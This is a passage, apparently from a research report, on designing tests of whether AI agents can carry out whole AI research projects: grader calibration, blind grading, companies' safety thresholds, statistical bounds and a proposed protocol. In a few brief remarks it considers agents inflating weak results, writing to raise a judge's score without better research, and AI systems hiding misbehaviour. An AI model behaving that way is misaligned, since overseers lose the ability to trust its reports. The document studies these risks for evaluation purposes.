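This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the new panel is 0.4 points more generous to every paper, or at least to papers as good as the new model's. Suppose the old panel gave the ten weak anchor papers an average of 2.0 and the ten strong ones 4.0, while the new panel gave them 2.8 and 4.0. The average difference is still 0.4, but the new panel is more generous only to the weak papers. A straight line through the two groups' averages would convert the new model's 4.2 to about 4.3 on the old scale, not 3.8.

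The anchor papers therefore have to cover the whole range of quality the evaluator expects to measure. Agents may not have written any strong papers yet, so some anchors would have to come from people.

Both panels also have to grade enough anchor papers. Suppose the gap between the two panels' grades varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of about one point. With four anchor papers, the estimate of the average gap has a standard error of 0.5 points, which is larger than the correction itself. With 25 papers, the standard error falls to 0.2. CRUX's two graded papers would be too few to link one panel to another.

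Published papers make poor anchors because a new panel might already know how earlier reviewers judged them. The reviews of CRUX's personas paper, for example, are public. An evaluator who plans to repeat a test should keep some graded papers private from the start.

Even with perfect anchors, the evaluator can't easily tell whether a new panel is more generous or the standard of good research has changed. A method that seemed original in 2026 may be familiar two years later, and a new panel would then give the old paper a lower grade. Correcting for that drop would raise the new model's grade. This is right if the evaluator wants to know how the new model's papers would have fared in 2026, but not if the evaluator wants to know whether its research is useful in 2028. Separate grades for soundness and originality would help, since the soundness of an old experiment should change less than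 its novelty.

AI judges need the same treatment, because an evaluator can use a version only while its developer offers it, and a new version may be stricter or more lenient. Grading the anchor papers with both versions would show any overall shift in strictness. It wouldn't show whether newer agents have learned to write in a way that raises the judge's scores without improving the research, so people would still have to grade some of the new papers.

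### Grading everyone's papers together

The evaluator can avoid part of the correction by having one panel grade papers by humans, old agents and new agents together, in random order and without names. Suppose the average grades are 4.5 for humans, 3.4 for old agents and 4.2 for new agents. The new agents then scored 0.8 points higher than the old ones and 0.3 points lower than humans. If the panel had been half a point stricter with everyone, neither difference would have changed.

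All three groups should answer the same questions. If the evaluator reused old agents' papers from an earlier test, the new agents might look better only because their questions were easier. Rerunning the old agents on the new questions would be safer and would link results across both tasks and graders.

Studies of agents' research have so far done only parts of this. CRUX's graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. In Lee and colleagues' study, scientists read anonymous papers, but there were no published human answers to the same problems to mix in with them.

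Removing the names may not be enough to hide who wrote a paper. CRUX's agents wrote so unclearly that a panel could learn to recognise their prose. The evaluator could put all papers into one format and have an editor correct the language, but not change the argument. The evaluator could also ask judges to guess who wrote each paper after grading it. If they are nearly always right, the grades may partly reflect their opinion of AI.

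Blind grading also rules out the most knowledgeable judges, the researchers who wrote the human paper, because they would recognise their own work. The evaluator would need other specialists, who would have to read the papers before the human one becomes public.

Comparing the agent's paper with a pool of human papers can show whether it is as good as they are, but not whether the agent would do better than people who had the same budget. To find that out, the evaluator would have to pay researchers to work on the question under the agent's limits.

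### Models that outsiders can't use

Everything above assumes that the evaluator can run each company's best model. METR's public list of horizons covers only released models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. According to The Indian Express, the unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic included those code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

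The internal models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone could argue this, thezvi notes, if those models were left out.

If an evaluator tests one company's internal model and another's public one, the first company may appear to be ahead only because it gave better access. The evaluator could instead compare public models with public models and internal models with internal ones, and date each model by when it finished training. Release dates would mislead, because a company may use one model for months before releasing it and release another almost as soon as it is trained.

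Comparison is also harder when companies use their own scales. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on Anthropic's own index. If OpenAI reported a similar acceleration on a different index, nobody could tell from the two figures which company had sped up more. For a comparison, both companies would have to run at least some of the same tests, preferably with an outsider checking the scores.

An internal model has no customer price, so a test that gives every agent the same budget in money needs another way to measure what the model uses. Evaluators could measure computing time, but companies use different chips, which makes their times hard to compare, and may not want to reveal how much a model needs. Giving every agent the same deadline is easier to enforce, but a company could then give its agent far more computing power than others get.

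Finally, testing an internal model can make unpublished research questions unusable for later tests, because the company's staff could read them or train the next model on them. METR requires providers that run open models for it to retain no data from its private tasks, and an evaluator would need the same promise from each AI company. Giving each question to all the companies' agents in the same week would at least prevent one company from preparing with questions that another had already seen.

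## What would a result have to show, and how many projects would it take?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each named a level of automated AI research at which they must take extra precautions. A test based on research projects could detect only some of these levels.

### The thresholds in the safety policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated AI R&D that the company can reach in two ways. The first, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline. Anthropic has to compare the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with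 the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling refers to the capabilities of AI systems. Anthropic (2026) reworded the policy in April because readers could have taken the earlier text to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity.

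On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. Zinner thinks this rule makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't say in the prospectus which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

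People with inside knowledge had disagreed about the earlier evidence too. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Thezvi reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed after METR assessed October's pace. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to the acceleration continuing over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

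According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. One plan is to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for signs of trouble from insiders, human or AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at its High level, and also during development for a model at its Critical level. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it produces a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework dates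 from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that a fivefold pace is too late a trigger. Six months at that pace would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the 2024 rate, which the essay rounds up to about three. It adds that nobody could measure the trigger, because OpenAI doesn't define "generation" or "several months". The essay proposes that OpenAI instead halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a NeurIPS paper, and that an independent body make the decision. This threshold is definite, but two months is about 330 working hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A horizon measured mostly on scored software tasks also wouldn't show that a model could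 write the paper.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost. A test of research projects could help show whether a model has reached the automation level, but not the acceleration level. The Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds divide in much the same way.

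| Threshold | What a test of research projects could contribute |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: a model could replace all researchers and engineers | Evidence against it if agents fail most projects. Success would leave open whether agents can choose the projects |
| Anthropic: AI progress doubles | Very little, because the evidence is in the company's records |
| OpenAI High: an assistant for every researcher | Little, because a trial of people working with the model fits better |
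| OpenAI Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Evidence against it if people write better papers. To support it, agents would have to beat the best researchers |
| OpenAI Critical: a generation in a fifth of the time | Very little, because the evidence is in the company's records |

### What evidence does each claim need?

The policies mix together the claims that people make about automated research. Each claim needs its own test.

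| Claim | Task and judge | Comparison | Result that would support it | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can do a research step | Real steps, such as debugging an experiment, scored by a program or a specialist | Researchers with the same step and budget | It matches most of them on steps it hasn't practised | It fails in several scaffolds and with larger budgets |
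| The agent can carry a whole project | Unpublished questions, graded by specialists who don't know who wrote each paper | Human papers on the same questions | Specialists accept its papers about as often as the human ones | Specialists accept many human papers and almost none of the agent's |
| The agent did a stated share of a company's research | A random sample of the company's work, with outside engineers reading the logs | Earlier months at the same company, with the dates hidden | The share holds up in hours as well as in tasks | Most of its tasks were small, or people rescued them |
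| Research goes faster because of AI | The company's overall progress, measured on a fixed set of tests | The pace expected without AI | Progress speeds up more than staff and computing power can explain | The pace is unchanged, or other causes explain it |

A test of whole projects can also provide some evidence about the last claim. Kirgis and colleagues note that many forecasts of self-improvement assume that researchers will hand whole projects to agents and judge whether the results advance their work. The authors who graded the agents' papers were in that position. An evaluator could also ask such authors how many weeks the agent's work would have saved them if they had had it at the start. A paper that deserves rejection may still contain a useful literature review or set of failed experiments. The answers would be guesses, but they could show that agents were useful long before anyone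 accepted their papers.

### Which mistake costs more?

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, asked for proposals for AI tests that could rule risks in as well as out. A test rules a risk in if a strong score is compelling evidence that the model has the dangerous ability. Easy tests can't do this, but they are good for ruling an ability out, because an agent that can't debug a training script can't run a research programme. As agents began to pass the easy tests, companies lost their simplest evidence that the agents lacked dangerous abilities. Hard tests are weaker for ruling risks out, because an agent can fail one and still be dangerous.

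For a safety threshold, missing an ability is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If a test wrongly clears a model, the company may use a capable research system without the safeguards it promised, and learn of the mistake only after that system has helped to build the next one. A false alarm costs money and delays a launch, but the company can correct it with more testing. However, staff who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real warning.

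Companies have already acted without proof that a model crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, and tightened its controls. Anthropic said in February that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

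When a company wants to hand over work, though, the worse mistake is to conclude wrongly that an agent can do alignment research alone, because the company may then build later models on false findings. The opposite mistake only means that it keeps paying people to do the research. A company could therefore reasonably treat the same result, say three accepted papers out of 15, as enough to tighten security but not enough to let the agent work unsupervised.

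Overstating share or pace can mislead investors and push competitors to hurry, while understating either can leave governments unprepared. An evaluator who can't tell which error is worse should publish the range of plausible values instead of a verdict.

### What can no successes prove?

Suppose an agent succeeds at a share *p* of all projects of a certain kind. The chance that it fails *n* independent projects in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

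upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Projects, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The two rejections in the CRUX experiment are therefore compatible with an agent that succeeds three times out of four. Lee and colleagues had each agent attempt 15 problems. Zero passes rule out a success rate above 18% for that agent on similar problems, under their very strict pass mark. If one project in a larger test succeeds, the evaluator needs 93 projects instead of 59 to keep the upper bound on the success rate below 5%.

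A success rate below 5% may still be high enough to matter. At $3,000 of API credit per attempt, an agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts costs $60,000 per success. A company could afford 1,000 attempts and would get about 50 good papers, if it could find them among the 950 bad ones.

These bounds assume that the judges are always right. If specialists accept only half of the human papers on the same questions, they would also reject about half of an agent's papers even if all of them were just as good. Zero acceptances in 59 attempts would then show only that fewer than about 10% of the agent's papers were as good as the human ones. Without human papers in the pool, the evaluator cannot make this correction.

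Judges can also accept bad papers by mistake. If they accept one bad paper in 20, an agent that writes 59 bad papers can expect about three acceptances and has a 95% chance of at least one. The evaluator would need to see seven acceptances before luck became an unlikely explanation. A second panel could check each accepted paper. If it had the same error rate and erred independently of the first, the chance that at least one bad paper would pass both panels would fall to 14%, though the second panel would also reject some good papers.

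### How many projects does a comparison take?

Measuring a change between two models usually takes more work than setting a bound for one. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their success rates and *p̄* the average of the two. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

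projects. For a rise from 30% to 60%, this gives 42 per model, or 84 in all. A rise from 30% to 45% would take 163 per model, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Small tests can still reveal very large differences. Suppose an old model fails all five of its projects and a new one succeeds at all five. If the five successes were distributed at random among the ten projects, the chance that the new model would get all of them would be 1 in 252. If the true success rates were 10% and 90%, seven projects per model would be enough for 80% power.

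Grades provide more information than acceptance decisions. If grades for one model's papers typically vary by about one point, an evaluator needs about 16 papers per model to detect an average improvement of one point. The grades of CRUX's two papers are also more informative than the 78% bound, because both papers scored well below a borderline acceptance.

### Shared questions and repeated runs

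Giving both models the same questions can remove some of the luck from a comparison, and it helps more when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. If the new model answers every question that the old one answered and some more, about 24 shared questions are enough to detect the rise from 30% to 60%. Sharing questions doesn't reduce the number needed if the two models' successes are independent.

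An upper bound can seem more certain than it is when papers share the same questions. Lee and colleagues collected 135 failed papers, and putting 135 into the formula gives a bound of 2.2%. But the papers came from nine agents working on only 15 questions. If those questions happened to be unusually hard, all nine agents would fail them for the same reason.

Repeated runs of one agent raise the same problem. If an agent attempts each of *q* questions *m* times, and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs on the same question, the runs are worth roughly

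effective number of projects = mq / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Four runs on each of 15 questions produce 60 papers. If results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, those papers provide about as much information as 24 independent projects. If all 60 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is then roughly 12%, instead of the 5% it would be if the papers were independent. Even unlimited runs on the same 15 questions would provide no more information than 30 independent projects, so the evaluator should usually spend the money on new questions. Repeats are mainly useful for measuring reliability.

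A fault in the scaffold can make results depend on each other even when the questions are different. If the scaffold loses the agent's instructions after two days, 59 failures may provide little more evidence than one. The evaluator should therefore try the whole setup on practice projects first.

### One protocol from start to finish

The protocol below, which no evaluator has adopted, illustrates one way to test whether an agent can carry out whole AI research projects. It combines precautions that earlier studies took separately and adds a few that none of them took.

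1. **Collect the questions.** The evaluator asks researchers for the central questions of papers they have finished but not yet published, and draws 59 at random from everything offered. No research group supplies more than one, and a question stays in the test once drawn. The authors agree not to post their papers until the agent's work is finished.
2. **Fix the criteria.** Before any run, each author writes down what a good answer would have to establish, without requiring a particular method. The evaluator publishes the budget, the pass mark, the treatment of cheating and the number of projects. A project succeeds if it passes an honesty check and at least two of three specialists recommend acceptance.
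3. **Run the agent.** Each run gets $3,000 of API credit, separate computing power and six days, in the best scaffold the evaluator can find. The agent may submit a paper or report that it found nothing worth publishing. The second option counts as a failure, but it removes the pressure to inflate a weak result.
4. **Record every intervention.** Staff may repair broken software but may not give research advice. The evaluator saves every message to the agent, and restarts a run from an earlier copy if someone has influenced a research decision.
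5. **Check honesty.** AI models compare each paper with the logs, and people examine every suspected contradiction.
6. **Grade the papers together.** The evaluator puts the agent's papers and the human papers into one format and mixes them, along with a few flawed papers and some anchor papers that later panels can regrade. The specialists aren't the original authors, and each records a grade before any discussion. The authors read the agent's papers afterwards, to catch errors that only they would notice.
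7. **Report everything.** The results include all 59 attempts, even those that crashed or ended early, as well as the acceptance rate of the human papers. Readers also learn what the company could see or cut before publication.

The API credit costs $177,000. Expert time would probably cost more. If three specialists read each of the 118 agent and human papers, the evaluator needs 354 reviews. At one day per review and $1,000 per day, the reviews would cost $354,000. That may be too low, since Kirgis and colleagues found that thorough grading takes days. The credit and the reviews together would still cost less than 1% of the $71 million that METR announced in August. Finding the specialists would be harder than finding the money, because the evaluator would need 118 of them if each read three papers.

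The evaluator can often stop much sooner. Showing that the success rate is below 5% requires all 59 projects to fail, so the evaluator can run them in batches and stop after any batch that contains a confirmed success. If the agent's papers earn acceptance 30% of the time, a first batch of 15 will contain at least one success in 99.5% of cases, and the test will end after $45,000 of credit. Grading the whole batch, instead of stopping at the first accepted paper, also gives a fair first estimate of the success rate.

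This kind of stopping adds no false reassurance, because the evaluator still needs 59 failures before declaring the ability absent. Other kinds can mislead, as when an evaluator compares two equally good models after every tenth project, up to five times, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The chance of wrongly finding a difference then rises to about 14%. To prevent this, the evaluator has to fix the number of checks beforehand and require stronger evidence at each one.

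### Would the answer come too late?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and a newer model, Mythos 5.2, within seven weeks. A test that takes three months could describe a model that the company no longer uses for research.

Recruiting authors and specialists takes much longer than running the agents. Lee and colleagues' agents took 1,943 hours to produce 135 papers, or about 14 hours each, and the AI judge took about 28 minutes per paper. With enough computers, all 59 six-day runs could finish within a week. The evaluator can recruit people before the model exists, but would have to renew the supply of questions regularly, because researchers won't delay their papers for long.

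A success also tends to stay informative longer than a failure. If an agent succeeds at a fair share of the projects, its successors probably can too, unless the company has deliberately limited them. If it fails, the finding may not hold for the next model. An evaluator who wants to rule out the ability therefore has to test often, while one who has shown that it exists can move on to a harder question.

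A company can allow for the delay by choosing an earlier trigger. Suppose it wants stronger safeguards in place before agents succeed at half of such projects, and it expects the success rate to take a year to climb from 10% to 50%. If the company requires the safeguards at 10%, a test that takes two months can still leave enough time to add them. If the climb takes only three months, even a fast test gives little protection, and the company needs the safeguards in place before it has the result.

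### Does AI progress need open-ended research?

A second objection is that the test may measure something AI companies hardly need, because many fairly simple ideas can add up to rapid progress, as in the nanoGPT speedrun. Anthropic's recent record supports this. METR estimates that the company's pace roughly doubled, yet Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR that R&D advances mainly with AI help rather than through fully autonomous work.

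An agent could therefore fail all 59 projects at a company that has already met Anthropic's threshold for pace. METR found that Anthropic's February risk argument left out this possibility. Failure on a project test doesn't rule out that AI is speeding up research.

The test is more useful for showing which work still depends on people. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, and a rising success rate on open projects would be one way to confirm that. If people still have to choose directions and recognise dead ends, the pace of research may depend on how many people can do this well, a limit that would disappear if agents learned to do it too.

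Open-ended research may also make up more of safety work than of capabilities work. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research could be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, for example when AI systems hide their misbehaviour. They recommend that companies track how quickly each kind of research is becoming automated. An evaluator could draw half the questions from each field and compare the results, though with 59 projects it could detect only a large gap. An agent that did well on capabilities questions but badly on safety questions would be concerning even if its average score looked unremarkable.

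### Earlier signs

Acceptance rates may stay near zero while agents improve a great deal, so an evaluator also needs measures that can register improvement sooner, such as average grades and the amount of help an agent needs. To measure help, the evaluator could restart the agent from the second day of a failed project with one sentence of advice from the author, such as a warning that five traits are too few. Agents may be close to working without help if one sentence often turns a rejected paper into an acceptable one, but they are probably further away if even a page of advice makes no difference.

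Tests of single research skills take even fewer resources. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. An evaluator could run such a test on 400 pairs of ideas with unpublished results, which would give a margin of error of about five percentage points, and repeat it with new pairs for each new model. But the test covers only ideas that a benchmark can score. Evaluators also can't know how much weight to give such a test until some agents have attempted whole projects and their test scores can be compared with the grades their papers received.
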